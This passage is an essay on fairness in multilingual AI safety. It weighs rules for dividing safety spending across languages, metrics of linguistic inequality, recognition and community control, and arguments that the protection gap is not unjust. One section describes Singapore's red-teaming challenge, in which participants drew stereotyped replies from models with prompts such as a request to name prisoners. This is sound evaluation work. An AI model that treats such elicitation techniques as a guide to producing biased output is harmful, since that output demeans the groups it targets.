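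Under Parfit's priority view, the answer depends on how much weight each group's users get, which the view does not specify. Spending on B avoids five times as many unsafe replies as spending on C, so the developer should choose C over B only if sparing a C user an unsafe reply counts more than five times as much as sparing a B user one. If the weights were proportional to each group's present risk, C's users would count 3.3 times as much, and the developer should choose B. If they were proportional to the square of the risk, C's users would count about 11 times as much, and the developer should choose C.

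The ceiling and maximin lead to different choices when the developer gets a second budget. With C at 8 percent, everyone is under the ceiling, so the developer can allocate by numbers and spend the new money on B. Under maximin, C still comes first because its rate is the highest. This would be true even if the money could only cut C's rate to 7.9 percent, avoiding 5,000 unsafe replies, when spending it on B would avoid 3 million. Crisp's chocolate example raises the same problem, which seems a strong reason to prefer a ceiling to maximin.

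But where the money goes depends heavily on the level of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 25 percent, every language already passes and the money goes to B. With a ceiling of 5 percent, both B and C fail, and the money can bring B's 100 million users under the ceiling but cannot get C below 8 percent. A developer who counts the people brought under the ceiling would choose B, while one who follows Crisp would have to weigh B's numbers against C's greater risk. The ceiling clearly favors funding C only when it lies between 8 and 20 percent and B is already under it.

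All these rules also treat a person's risk as a measure of how well off she is. Someone could object that an A user who gets an unsafe reply is no better off than a C user who gets one, even though her language is safer. On that view, priority should go to the people the model will actually harm, most of whom speak A. But the developer can't identify them in advance, and before anyone has sent a message, a C user can fairly complain that she runs ten times the risk of an A user. Philosophers disagree about whether priority should depend on risks or outcomes, and the choice makes a large difference here.

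### Turning the rules into measures

Researchers on language technology have built some of these ideas into formulas. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, propose an average in which each language's weight depends on its number of speakers. They start with utility, which is a system's performance in a language divided by the best possible performance. The average is then

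average = sum over all languages of (weight × utility)

where

weight of a language = (its speakers)^τ ÷ sum over all languages of (speakers)^τ

The exponent τ ranges from 0, where every language counts equally, to 1, where each language counts in proportion to its number of speakers, so the result mostly reflects a typical speaker's experience. Blasi and colleagues used the measure for tasks such as translation and question answering, but it also works if utility is defined as the share of safe replies.

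In the three-language example, counting people equally (exponent 1) gives an average of (500 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.94 + 5 × 0.80) ÷ 605, or about 0.972. Counting languages equally (exponent 0) gives (0.98 + 0.94 + 0.80) ÷ 3, or about 0.907, which makes the model look a good deal less safe. The developer raises the average most by spending on B at exponent 1 and on C at exponent 0. The best choice switches from C to B at an exponent of about 0.46.

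Blasi and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. With an exponent near 1, the average would rise most from improving technology for populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current technology generally serves well. With intermediate values, the priorities were languages with many speakers and poor technology, including Yoruba, Amharic and Bengali. With values near 0, the priorities were languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

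A lower exponent gives more weight to small languages whether or not they are badly served, so it doesn't give priority to the worst off. Two languages with the same number of speakers have the same weight at every exponent, even if one has excellent protection and the other has almost none. Blasi and colleagues also warn that the link between test performance and real benefit may be far from linear. Raising the share of safe replies from 40 to 50 percent, for instance, might do little for someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot.

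*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) applies the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to the performance of language technology in English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The coefficient is 0 if a system performs equally well in every language and approaches 1 if it works in only one. It falls when a weak language gains at the expense of a strong one, and also when every language gains the same amount.

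The Gini coefficient has a trap when researchers apply it to safety. It depends on ratios, so it matters whether they count safe replies or unsafe ones:

| | Average, exponent 1 | Average, exponent 0 | Gini, safe replies | Gini, unsafe replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.044 | 0.43 |
| Money goes to A | 0.976 | 0.908 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Money goes to B | 0.977 | 0.917 | 0.044 | 0.48 |
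| Money goes to C | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.014 | 0.25 |

The three languages are almost equal when measured by safe replies, but about as unequal as incomes in a rather unequal country when measured by unsafe replies. Spending on B slightly reduces inequality in safe replies, from 0.0441 to 0.0436, but clearly increases inequality in unsafe ones. A developer that wanted to look fair could therefore report whichever figure was lower.

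Missing tests also make inequality hard to measure. For one of the tasks Khanuja and colleagues studied, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the test set covered only English, Hindi and Urdu. If the other 20 languages count as zero, the Gini coefficient is at least 0.87, however well a model would do in them. Leaving them out would make performance look much more equal than anyone knows it to be.

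Khanuja and colleagues also use their measures to divide a budget for labelling data. A program estimates how much each additional batch of examples in one language would help all the others, then allocates the next batch where it would produce the largest combined rise in Blasi's speaker-weighted average and fall in the Gini coefficient. The two count equally by default, but users can change the weights. The method is useful partly because it counts benefits that spread between languages. In the same experiments, Hindi was generally a better starting point than English for training models on other Indian languages, so work on a big language may help its smaller neighbors. The three-language example does not include this effect.

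Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, consider a developer who must choose between finished models, none of which is best in every language. Researchers usually pick the model with the highest average score. Choudhury and Deshpande instead recommend maximin, which means choosing the model that performs best in its worst language and breaking ties by comparing the second-worst languages.

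They reject equal accuracy as the goal because it could lead a developer to pick a worse model overall, especially when languages start with very unequal data. They also point out that a utilitarian developer has a reason to use maximin if the developer doesn't know how much each language will matter after release and wants to guard against the worst case. This argument is weaker than it may seem when applied to AI safety, because developers have a reasonable idea of how many people speak each language.

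The difference can be large. Choudhury and Deshpande reexamined published results for four models on nine multilingual tests. XLM-R had the best average on all nine, but MMTE ranked first on three under maximin. On a test of labelling parts of speech, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE 72.3, while their scores in their worst languages were 15.9 and 43.1. A developer who chose by average would gain 0.3 points on average and lose 27 points in the worst-served language. The models are long out of date, but a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot could face the same trade-off.

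Maximin depends entirely on the worst score, which often comes from the least reliable test. Faruna's test of West African languages had 14 prompts, so one more unsafe reply would change a rate by 7 percentage points. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking unusually high or low scores before applying any rule. For a small language, that means finding more native speakers to review the replies.

### Languages or people

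Choudhury and Deshpande treat languages themselves as the recipients of justice, for the practical reason that scores on standard tests are a poor measure of how useful a system is to anyone. But bad advice can't harm a language. Frankfurt, Parfit and Crisp are all concerned with how well individuals' lives go, and anyone defending a rule that gives every language equal weight has to explain why a C user should count 100 times as much as an A user.

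*UniMax* (2023) describes a method for sampling languages in training data as evenly as possible without repeating scarce text so often that it harms the model. More even sampling can seem fairer, but the paper ends with the same doubt about whether "language" is the right unit to equalize.

A model can also serve speakers of the same language unequally. Blasi and colleagues found that a question-answering system was about 10 percent less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. A model could meet a minimum for Swahili on average and still leave many Tanzanians below it. Ensuring that people have enough would require testing for such differences, at least between dialects with many speakers.

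There is still a case for planning by language, because developers write tests and hire reviewers one language at a time and seldom know much about the lives of individual users. A sensible compromise is to organize the work by language but judge the outcome by what happens to people.

### Who sets the minimum

A minimum could be relative to English or absolute. A relative rule might require a developer to keep every language's rate of unsafe replies below twice the English rate. This limits inequality, but a model that was equally dangerous in every language would pass. An absolute rule, such as the 10 percent ceiling, avoids that problem but needs a reason for choosing that number.

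Philosophers give little help with how high to set the minimum. Crisp considers setting his threshold where people's needs are met, but rejects this because a compassionate observer would still want to help people whose needs were met if they were poor and others around them were very rich. His own intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. He admits that such questions are hard to answer, and a developer can't derive an acceptable rate of unsafe replies from that intuition.

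The most defensible starting point is probably Gabriel's condition that the most disadvantaged must not be worse off with the technology than without it. Above that level, the minimum should depend on the type of harm, because a single percentage for all unsafe replies would hide differences in severity. One bad reply in ten might be tolerable if the bad replies repeat a mild stereotype, but it is hard to accept when people write about suicide or ask how much medicine to give a child.

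Whoever sets the minimum has interests of their own. A developer that sets its own minimum saves money by setting it low, and an industry body has much the same incentive. A government may know local conditions better, but it may care little about its minority languages or want to count political criticism as harmful. Yoruba speakers know best how a bad reply in Yoruba harms them, but someone would have to organize and pay for their involvement.

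A guaranteed minimum also involves part of the cost that made equality look impossible. A developer has to test the model in a language to know whether it meets the minimum there, so guaranteeing it in every language means testing in all 7,000. The developer can reduce the cost, perhaps by testing only for the gravest harms, but still has to find people who can read the replies. The guarantee will probably cover only the languages in which a company offers its product, and speakers of other languages will get whatever protection happens to carry over.

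The size of the budget needs justifying too. The example gave the developer enough money for only one language, but a company chooses how much to spend on safety. If ten more reviewers would bring C under the ceiling, and the company could easily afford them, it is partly responsible for having to choose between B and C. On Crisp's principle, it couldn't defend the small budget by pointing to better features for people who already have enough.

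### Speaker numbers and past neglect

Allocating by number of speakers, which counts people equally, would be a large improvement for most speakers of neglected languages, because many large languages are now poorly served. Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate economic output of a language's users predicted how many research papers it gets much better than the number of users did. By Joshi and colleagues' figures, Somali would have had about 60 percent as much labelled data as Dutch if data had been allocated by number of speakers, but it had only about 3 percent as many datasets.

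Counting current users would be much worse than counting speakers. Yoruba speakers who switch to English or give up on the model drop out of the Yoruba count, so a company that allocates safety work by current use will treat the result of its own neglect as a reason to keep neglecting the language. The user numbers in the three-language example have the same problem. C might have 5 million users because it has few speakers, or because most of its speakers have given up on the model.

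Small languages fare badly by either measure. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) compares the availability of language models with speaker numbers around the world and calls for transparent, needs-based allocation of resources. It also points to the European Union's institutional support for minority languages. Such support can compensate for a small market, but it helps only people whose governments are willing and able to fund it.

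Need-based rules do more for small languages, but they depend only on how people fare now. If two speakers face the same risk, they have the same claim, even if researchers ignored one speaker's language for decades and the other's is hard to model for purely technical reasons. Choudhury and Deshpande describe a different approach, in which gaps are unfair if they are due to luck, such as a grammar unlike that of English, but may be acceptable if they reflect how much work went into a language. This is hard to apply to Yoruba because its speakers mostly didn't decide how much work researchers did on it, so from their point of view the lack of work was bad luck too.

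Some languages have few speakers partly because of government policy. For about a century, Norwegian schools pressed Sami children to give up their language, which is one reason North Sami has few speakers today. Allocating safety work by number of speakers would give the language less because of that policy. A guaranteed minimum would protect the remaining speakers, but it would treat them like any other small group with a weak model. If they are also owed redress, the claim is mainly against Norway, and a chatbot developer can't settle it by giving less weight to speaker numbers.

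## The case that recognition and control matter more than shares

A developer could give North Sami speakers the same rate of unsafe replies as English speakers without asking any Sami speakers what makes a reply unsafe. Its staff would write a list of harms in California, translate the test prompts, and keep working until the two rates matched. Someone who cares only about equal protection, or about a guaranteed minimum, would have little to object to. On another view, the main wrong would remain, because outsiders would have decided, and would continue to decide, what Sami speakers need protection from. People who hold this view ask who defines harm, and whether a community can change the system or refuse it.

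### Redistribution and recognition

The view takes much of its vocabulary from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. Her *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics* (1996) separates claims for redistribution, meaning a fairer division of resources, from claims for recognition, meaning a society where people don't have to adopt the majority's norms to be respected as equals. One injustice of recognition is cultural domination, in which people have to live with another culture's ways of interpreting and communicating, which are alien or hostile to their own. A plausible small example is a chatbot that reads every Yoruba message by the conventions of American English.

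Fraser argues that fair shares don't prevent such injustices. A Black banker on Wall Street may have plenty of money and full legal rights and still be unable to get a taxi. More money wouldn't help him, because the problem is a shared pattern of valuing some people less. A theory that covers only resources and rights leaves out this pattern.

In Fraser's account, misrecognition consists of institutional practices that keep people from taking part in social life as peers. She calls the standard they violate participatory parity. A Yoruba speaker with a complaint therefore has to show that the company's normal way of working shuts people like her out of something that others take part in. She doesn't have to show that a translated safety test upset her, or that anyone at the company looks down on Yoruba. Outsiders can check for this exclusion by finding out who wrote the prompts and which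 languages the reviewers read.

Fraser's thesis is that "justice today requires both redistribution and recognition", not that recognition matters more. In one of her examples, a skilled white worker loses his job because of a speculative merger, and his complaint is about distribution and has little to do with respect. Putting recognition first therefore needs a further argument. The best one is probably that someone has to decide which replies are unsafe before anyone can compare rates of unsafe replies, and whoever decides this also decides what "equal protection" will protect people from.

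Milioni's *Linguistic Justice Beyond Distribution* makes a similar argument about linguistic justice. It identifies two wrongs that theories about benefits and burdens can't address by themselves. One is preventing members of marginalized groups from using the language they choose in private communication. The other is imposing one group's terms and definitions on another, which is what the developer in California does. Doubling the number of Sami test prompts wouldn't correct this, because the prompts would still be based on someone else's definitions.

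### Wronged as a knower

In *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) describes a related kind of injustice, in which someone is "wronged specifically in their capacity as a knower". It has two forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or can't get others to understand it, because their society lacks the concepts. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before there was a term for it.

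Suppose a Yoruba-speaking reviewer reports that a reply is dangerous, and the developer sides with an automated judge that rated the reply safe. If the developer would have believed an English-speaking reviewer, this looks like testimonial injustice. The case would be different if the developer had good evidence that the automated judge was more accurate in Yoruba, but that is unlikely at present.

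Hermeneutical injustice fits less well. Yoruba speakers have an idiom for despair and understand each other when they use it. When a model takes the idiom as a complaint about tiredness, the speaker is harmed because the developer lacks the concept.

People also sometimes apply Fricker's idea more broadly than she does. *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* (Maitra 2010) explains that Fricker distinguishes it from the unfair distribution of goods such as education and information. On her account, a shortage of Yoruba training data is therefore a distributive problem. A developer that had plenty of Yoruba text but, out of prejudice, ignored what its Yoruba reviewers said would commit the wrong she describes.

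### When the design favors a language

Some researchers think that language technology can itself impose one group's concepts on another. They call this language modelling bias, which occurs when a technology's design makes it represent or process some languages less accurately than others, so that speakers of those languages have to simplify or adapt what they say. They deliberately exclude shortages of data and stereotypes in the data from this definition.

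A mainstream translation program turned the English sentence "My brother is three years younger than me" into a grammatical Hungarian sentence that means "My elder brother is three years younger than me." Hungarian speakers normally use one word for an elder brother and another for a younger one, and their general word, *fiútestvér*, is rare. The program used *bátyám*, a common word that means "my elder brother." Translations into Japanese, Korean and Mongolian had the same error.

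Japanese is one of the best-resourced languages in the world, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. Design doesn't fully explain the example either, because the program chose the word based on word frequency in its training text. Newer models may well get this sentence right.

A clearer case is a type of multilingual dictionary that attaches the words of every language to a list of about 100,000 meanings, nearly all taken from an English dictionary. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice. When the dictionary links these words through the English word "rice", the distinction disappears, and adding more Swahili words won't restore it because the list has no separate entries for cooked and uncooked rice.

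A list of harms can have the same fault. If it has headings for race and religion but none for caste, a reviewer in India has to put a caste insult under the wrong heading or leave it out. Writing another thousand Hindi prompts under the existing headings won't fix this.

### What nine countries counted as harmful

An exercise in Singapore shows how much such a list can miss. In November and December 2024, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized a red-teaming challenge, in which outsiders try to get harmful replies from AI models. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

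IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) explains how the organizers drew up the list of harms. They started from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a common test based on social biases in the English-speaking United States. They then asked 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology for at least ten examples each from their own countries. Each national group voted on its priorities.

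| Country | Top three concerns | A stereotype that participants named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | National identity, region, gender | People from Shanghai are cunning |
| India | Caste, religion, gender | Brahmins are more intelligent |
| Indonesia | Social class, region, religion | People from the east are primitive |
| Japan | Gender, social class, ethnicity | Women shouldn't have roles with much responsibility |
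| Malaysia | Ethnicity, religion, social class | Malays are laid back |
| Singapore | Ethnicity, religion, social class | Poorer people are lazy |
| South Korea | Gender, region, appearance | Women from Busan are aggressive |
| Thailand | National identity, social class, region | Rural people are unsophisticated |
| Vietnam | Region, gender, age | Northerners are stingy |

Five of the nine groups put region in their top three, but the American benchmark has no category for region or caste. It does cover age, but the Vietnamese participants were worried about prejudice against the young, in a society that treats older people as wiser. A translated test that looked for slights against the old would have missed that prejudice.

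IMDA told participants to write as ordinary users would. At the in-person event they flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Another 308 people took part online, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions.

In one case, a participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and left the model to name them. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A Singaporean would recognize three ethnic stereotypes in the story, though it contains no insult and a reader in Ohio would probably see nothing wrong with it. The request was in English, so finding the harm took local knowledge rather than a regional language. In another case, a user wrote in Hindi that a man was very dirty and asked what his job might be. The model's suggestions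 included sewer cleaner and carcass disposal worker, jobs that Indian society has long left to the lowest castes.

Annotators accepted 67 percent of the flagged replies in regional languages and 49 percent of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns about confounding factors. The percentages cover only replies that participants had already flagged, so they don't measure how often the models fail. In IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025), an earlier account of the challenge, participants from some countries found it easier to get harmful replies in English.

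The two sets of replies also had different judges at the in-person event. Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English replies, while an annotator appointed for each country scored those in that country's language. This could explain part of the difference, because someone in Singapore may be less likely to notice an insult to people from a particular Indian state. If so, the scoring of the English replies left out some of the local knowledge that the exercise was meant to bring in.

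Local judges don't settle every case, because they disagree too. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, and a participant flagged this as regional bias. IMDA's report notes that many people in India do look for a partner from their own region, so penalizing the model may be unfair.

The participants had real influence over which stereotypes counted, but the organizers chose stereotypes as the subject. The next round, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), tested whether AI apps leak data. A Thai expert who thought bad medical advice was the bigger danger had no obvious way to get it tested in either round.

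### Taking part in the decisions

Fraser later added representation, meaning who takes part in decisions, to distribution and recognition. Mor (2025), in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, applies all three to language models. Mor objects to the term "low-resource language" because its neutral wording hides the politics that left some languages without resources and makes the gap look natural. Mor proposes "digitally marginalized language" instead.

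On distribution, Mor describes a vicious circle. Data and annotators are easier to find for a well-resourced language, so researchers build better systems for it, which lead to more data and still better systems. Recognition concerns the low cultural value that institutions give to other languages. Mor argues that translating between these languages and English doesn't fix this, because it makes access depend on assimilation. But Mor counts missing data and poor performance both as unfair distribution and as signs of misrecognition, so it is hard to tell from this evidence whether misrecognition is a separate wrong.

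Mor's case about representation is stronger. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, covered companies whose models are used worldwide, but it did not explicitly address language. Many organizations joined the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but Mor found no sign of any that specialized in language. Mor also found that AI companies lacked complaint channels like those on social media platforms.

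Fraser uses the all-affected principle to decide who should have a say. Under this principle, everyone governed by an institution has standing to make claims about it, wherever they live. Rawls's principles may not apply across borders, but Fraser's gives the student in Ibadan standing against a Californian company because its rules apply to her.

Mor also points out that automated moderation can mistake sarcasm, political criticism or a reclaimed insult for abuse. A platform may then delete the post or ban its author. This is probably the best example for the recognition view, because the author needs a say in the rules, and a larger share of the protection would make her worse off.

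### Why a community might say no

A community with real control could also decide not to take part. In "Decolonising Speech and Language Technology" (2020), the linguist Steven Bird argues that technologists tend to treat Indigenous languages as data for the taking. Bird thinks this can push aside the people who have authority over local knowledge, and so repeat one of the causes of language loss. He wants researchers to start from what a community is trying to do. Often that is to pass knowledge from old to young, and a chatbot may not help much with that.

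Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known example of a community keeping control of its data. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. It has refused to give the recordings to outside technology companies. Its license, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, requires any use of the data to benefit Māori. The wider principle, that Māori should govern data that comes from them, is called Māori data sovereignty.

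A community can have good reasons to refuse to hand over recordings of its language. New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking Māori, and many Māori don't want a foreign company to profit from selling the language back to them. Learners could also pick up mistakes from a popular product that produces poor Māori. And because recordings are very hard to remove from a model, a community gives up most of its bargaining power when it hands them over.

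How much harm it does to withhold texts from developers depends on what alternatives people have. Nearly all Māori speakers also speak English, and Te Hiku has built its own tools. The student's neighbor in Ibadan speaks only Yoruba. If a Yoruba organization withheld its texts, the neighbor might get worse protection without having been asked. It is also unclear which organization could speak for 42 million people in three countries.

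A community that refuses to share its data doesn't necessarily keep its language out of a model. A company can train on whatever it finds on the web, and the model may then produce the language without any local review, which could be the worst outcome for safety. The community might do better to withhold its data from general training but help write the safety tests.

Control by a community can also mean control by its more powerful members. Mor notes that dominant members of marginalized language groups sometimes silence women, gay people and people with disabilities. In Singapore, none of the nine groups put sexual orientation or disability in its top three, although the Indonesian participants named stereotypes that link gay people with AIDS and immorality. Each list had only three places, so the experts may still have thought such stereotypes harmful. But a developer that tested only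 for local priorities would not test for these stereotypes. Under participatory parity, gay Indonesians have a claim against their own community as well as the developer, so local control needs limits.

### The distributive reply

If a model tells the student in Ibadan to get more sleep when she is thinking about suicide, she is in danger whoever wrote the safety tests. If a translated test would have caught that reply, she has strong reason to want the test now, even if strangers run it. People nearly everywhere agree that suicide and poisoning are harms, so the argument about who defines harm is much weaker for these cases than for stereotypes or political speech. Recognizing the idiom still requires local knowledge, but a developer can hire people who have it without giving them any control.

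A defender of distribution can also say that voice is one more thing to distribute. A company could give speakers of each language votes on the list of harms, a veto over some uses of their data, or money to run their own tests. Some theories of justice already include nonmaterial goods among the things to distribute. As Fraser acknowledges, Rawls counts self-respect among the primary goods, and Kymlicka proposes adding access to an intact culture.

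Fraser finds these theories unsatisfactory because, as in the banker example, resources and rights don't remove a pattern of disrespect. Kymlicka's proposal has a further problem. It suits groups with clear boundaries, but many people in Ibadan move between Yoruba, Pidgin and English in a single conversation.

The distributive reply seems right about control but weaker about respect. A company can distribute votes on the list of harms, even though a vote, unlike money, lets people change the rules that produced the disrespect. But it can't distribute respect in the same way. If five Yoruba reviewers have seats on a panel and their colleagues routinely discount what they say, the reviewers still suffer the wrong Fricker describes, even though the shares are equal.

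The two views can recommend different uses of the same money. Suppose a developer can afford either 4,000 prompts translated from its English tests or 400 that Yoruba speakers write about harms they have chosen. Someone who cares only about distribution would pick whichever set does more to protect Yoruba speakers, which could easily be the 400 if the translated prompts miss harms that matter locally. Someone who puts recognition first has a reason to pick the 400 even if they prevent somewhat less harm. That choice is reasonable if the extra harm is a few more mild stereotypes, but much harder to defend if it is people acting on dangerous advice.

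## The case that the gap is not an injustice

People who argue for equal protection, a guaranteed minimum or community control all agree that a developer bears some moral responsibility when its model protects Hausa speakers less than English speakers. There are five arguments against this view, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

### Better than no service

A mother in Kano, in northern Nigeria, who speaks only Hausa, asks a chatbot about her child's fever at night, when the clinic is shut. It tells her to keep the child drinking, gives a dose of paracetamol for the child's weight, and lists the signs that mean she should go to a hospital at once. An English speaker would have got a clearer and more reliable answer. But nobody made the mother use the chatbot, she paid nothing, and without it she would have had no advice. The company had no duty to offer a Hausa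 service at all, so it is hard to see how it wrongs her by offering one that leaves her better off.

This reasoning applies what the philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim. The claim is that if one party may permissibly refuse to deal with another, dealing can't be morally worse than refusing, as long as both sides consent, both benefit and the deal harms nobody else. The reason, according to Guzmán and Munger's *A Theory of Just Market Exchange* (2019), is that two people can't act immorally by benefiting each other if each had the right to walk away.

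The usual example is sweatshops. According to Barnes (2013) in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, their defenders point out that workers choose these jobs and have no similar source of income. If a factory owner is permitted to stay away from a town, and the townspeople prefer bad jobs to no jobs, it seems odd to condemn the owner more for opening a factory than for staying away. Many people still think sweatshop owners exploit their workers, and *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* traces much of the philosophical interest in such cases to this conflict.

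Wertheimer himself rejected the claim, and Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) gives a good counterexample. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passerby can save one or both of them, but either way the rubble will crush his arms. Most people think he may stay out, since the sacrifice is so large. But if he goes in, it would be wrong to save only one child when he could save both without further injury. Saving one is better for that child than staying out and no worse for the other, yet it is wrong and staying out is not. So a person can be free not to help and still have duties about how to help if he does.

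Similarly, a developer may have no duty to offer a Hausa service, but once it offers one, it may have to include any protection that costs it little, such as a Nigerian emergency number instead of an American one. The counterexample gives critics less support when protection is expensive. If a proper safety test in Hausa costs a lot, a developer that skips it isn't like someone who leaves the second child behind for no reason, and its critics need a further argument about how much it should spend.

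According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who think a mutually beneficial deal can be exploitative say that such exploitation is wrong because it is unfair. But Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that unfairness can't be what makes exploitation wrong. If he is right, critics of the Hausa service would have to name a fault other than unfairness.

All of this assumes that the service benefits the mother, which it may not. Suppose 1,000 parents ask in Hausa about a fever. The model gives good advice to 900 of them, useless advice to 80 and a dangerous dose to 20. The nonworseness claim is about dealings between two parties, so the benefit to the 900 doesn't make the dealings with the other 100 mutually beneficial. The 20 suffer something closer to what philosophers call harmful exploitation, which leaves people worse off than they were before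 and worse off than they were entitled to be.

A defender could answer that every parent faced the same odds beforehand, and that a 90 percent chance of good advice was worth a 2 percent chance of a bad dose. That might be true, but the defender would have to test in Hausa to know the odds, and the parents would need to know them too in order to accept the risk. Guzmán and Munger themselves hold that a just exchange must balance nonworseness against true voluntariness, which they call euvoluntariness. A mother who trusts a dose because the Hausa is fluent has not agreed to a 2 percent risk in any strong sense.

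"No service" may also be the wrong comparison. Some of the 1,000 parents would otherwise have woken a neighbor who is a nurse, or waited for the pharmacy to open. The chatbot could be much better than nothing and still worse than the nurse. If so many people stop calling a Hausa health line that its funder closes it, people who never used the chatbot lose the line too, and the deal no longer meets the condition that it harm nobody else. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to do more than score the model's replies. They would have to compare outcomes for people with and without access to the service, including where they went for help.

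Part of the argument holds even if the service wrongs its users. If a rule made the company choose between full protection and withdrawal, the company might withdraw and leave the mother with nothing. This is a serious objection to a badly designed rule, as it is to a ban on sweatshops, but a practice can be unfair even when banning it would make things worse.

### Justice among people who share a state

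Thomas Nagel's "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) can support a different argument. Nagel was writing about the world economy, but if he is right, a company in California does not owe Hausa speakers in Kano any kind of equality.

Nagel starts from an argument by Thomas Hobbes. A just society needs large numbers of people to follow common rules, and they can rely on one another to do so only if a state enforces those rules. The state forces its members to obey and also claims to act in their name, so they bear some responsibility for the inequalities its rules produce. For both reasons, Nagel thinks, they can demand to know why the rules leave some people worse off through an accident of birth. People outside the state can't make that demand, since nobody expects them to uphold the rules or answer for them.

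Nagel argues that trade doesn't create the relation that gives rise to claims of distributive justice. In his view, the Brazilian who grows his coffee and the Filipino worker who assembles his computer are only parties to a bargain with him, and their claims of justice are against their own societies. By that standard, a chatbot user in Kano has an even weaker tie to the developer, since she can stop using the product at any time.

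Nagel finds it difficult to choose between his view and its rival, cosmopolitanism. He grants that it looks arbitrary for people's prospects to depend on which country they were born in, and that his view suits people in rich countries very well. He still thinks his view is probably right.

Nagel's view still leaves developers with humanitarian duties. He holds that everyone has basic rights against violence and coercion, and a duty to rescue people from immediate danger if the sacrifice isn't serious. These duties depend on how badly off someone is in absolute terms, not on how others fare. A company that knew its model was giving parents dangerous dosing advice in Hausa, and could stop it without serious sacrifice, could hardly defend itself by citing Nagel. On his view, a Hausa speaker can't complain that English speakers get something better, but she can still claim some minimum of protection,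 close to what the sufficiency view would give her.

Cosmopolitans reject the starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes Thomas Pogge's description of nationality as "just one further deep contingency", like race or the class of one's parents. Simon Caney imagines two societies, one rich and one very poor, that know of each other but have no contact. He can find no reason why a person in the rich society is entitled to more than a person in the poor one with the same talents, needs and willingness to work. His critics imagine that Atlantis rises from the sea and its inhabitants each own a few diamonds. If people are owed equality simply as human beings, a world that was perfectly just has become unjust, and the Atlanteans must share their diamonds. Many people find that hard to accept, and the exchange tends to end with each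 side relying on its own example.

Other critics look for a fault inside the argument. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, points out that "justice requires institutions" may mean either that no duties of justice arise until the institutions exist, or that people need institutions to carry out duties they already have. On the second reading, the lack of a world body that could hold AI developers to account is a reason to create one, and doesn't show that the developers owe nothing. Abizadeh shows that this reading fits theories that base justice on cooperation. Against Nagel, who bases justice on coercion, Abizadeh objects instead that the argument rests on a "perverse normative principle". Roughly, the principle implies that a power which claims to act for people owes them more than one which merely coerces them.

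Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, presents a dilemma about inequalities that come from luck. If there is nothing wrong with them, it is hard to see why they should become wrong once a state is responsible for them, because being responsible for something harmless is no fault. If there is something wrong with them, they are wrong across borders too, and people who contribute to them have some reason to set up institutions that would reduce them.

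Miklosi reads Nagel as holding that global inequality is a poor subject for justice partly because nobody in particular produces it. In world trade, millions of people buy and sell, each acting permissibly, and no single agent is to blame for the total. With a protection gap, by contrast, one company with a board and a chain of command decides which languages to test. Nagel could still say that the company doesn't act in the name of Hausa speakers, but he couldn't say that no one is responsible for the gap.

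Another way around Nagel is to ask what people can do and be, instead of how they are related. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) applies this idea, the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, to AI. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires, including life, bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and argues that everyone should reach a threshold level of each. She also proposes ten principles for the global order, one of which makes multinational companies responsible for promoting these capabilities in the regions where they operate. This responsibility applies even without a shared state, so a developer that does business in Kano fails in its duty if its model's advice in Hausa damages people's health.

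Sahebi and Formosa include the "digital language divide" among the injustices they describe. They point out that early versions of ChatGPT translated into French and Chinese better than into Javanese, but this is weak evidence about the newest models. The *Time* investigation they cite is more telling. It found that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling violent and sexual material to help make ChatGPT safer. If the resulting protection is weaker in Swahili than in English, then some of the people who built it, and their families, get less of it than people who contributed nothing. Nagel would call this one more bargain, but it seems a fairly strong reason to doubt that bargains are always enough.

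Sen objected to a fixed list of capabilities because he thought each society should settle such matters by public discussion, and other critics find Nussbaum's list too Western. A threshold also supports a claim to enough protection, not equal protection, which brings the capabilities approach close to Nagel's humanitarian duties.

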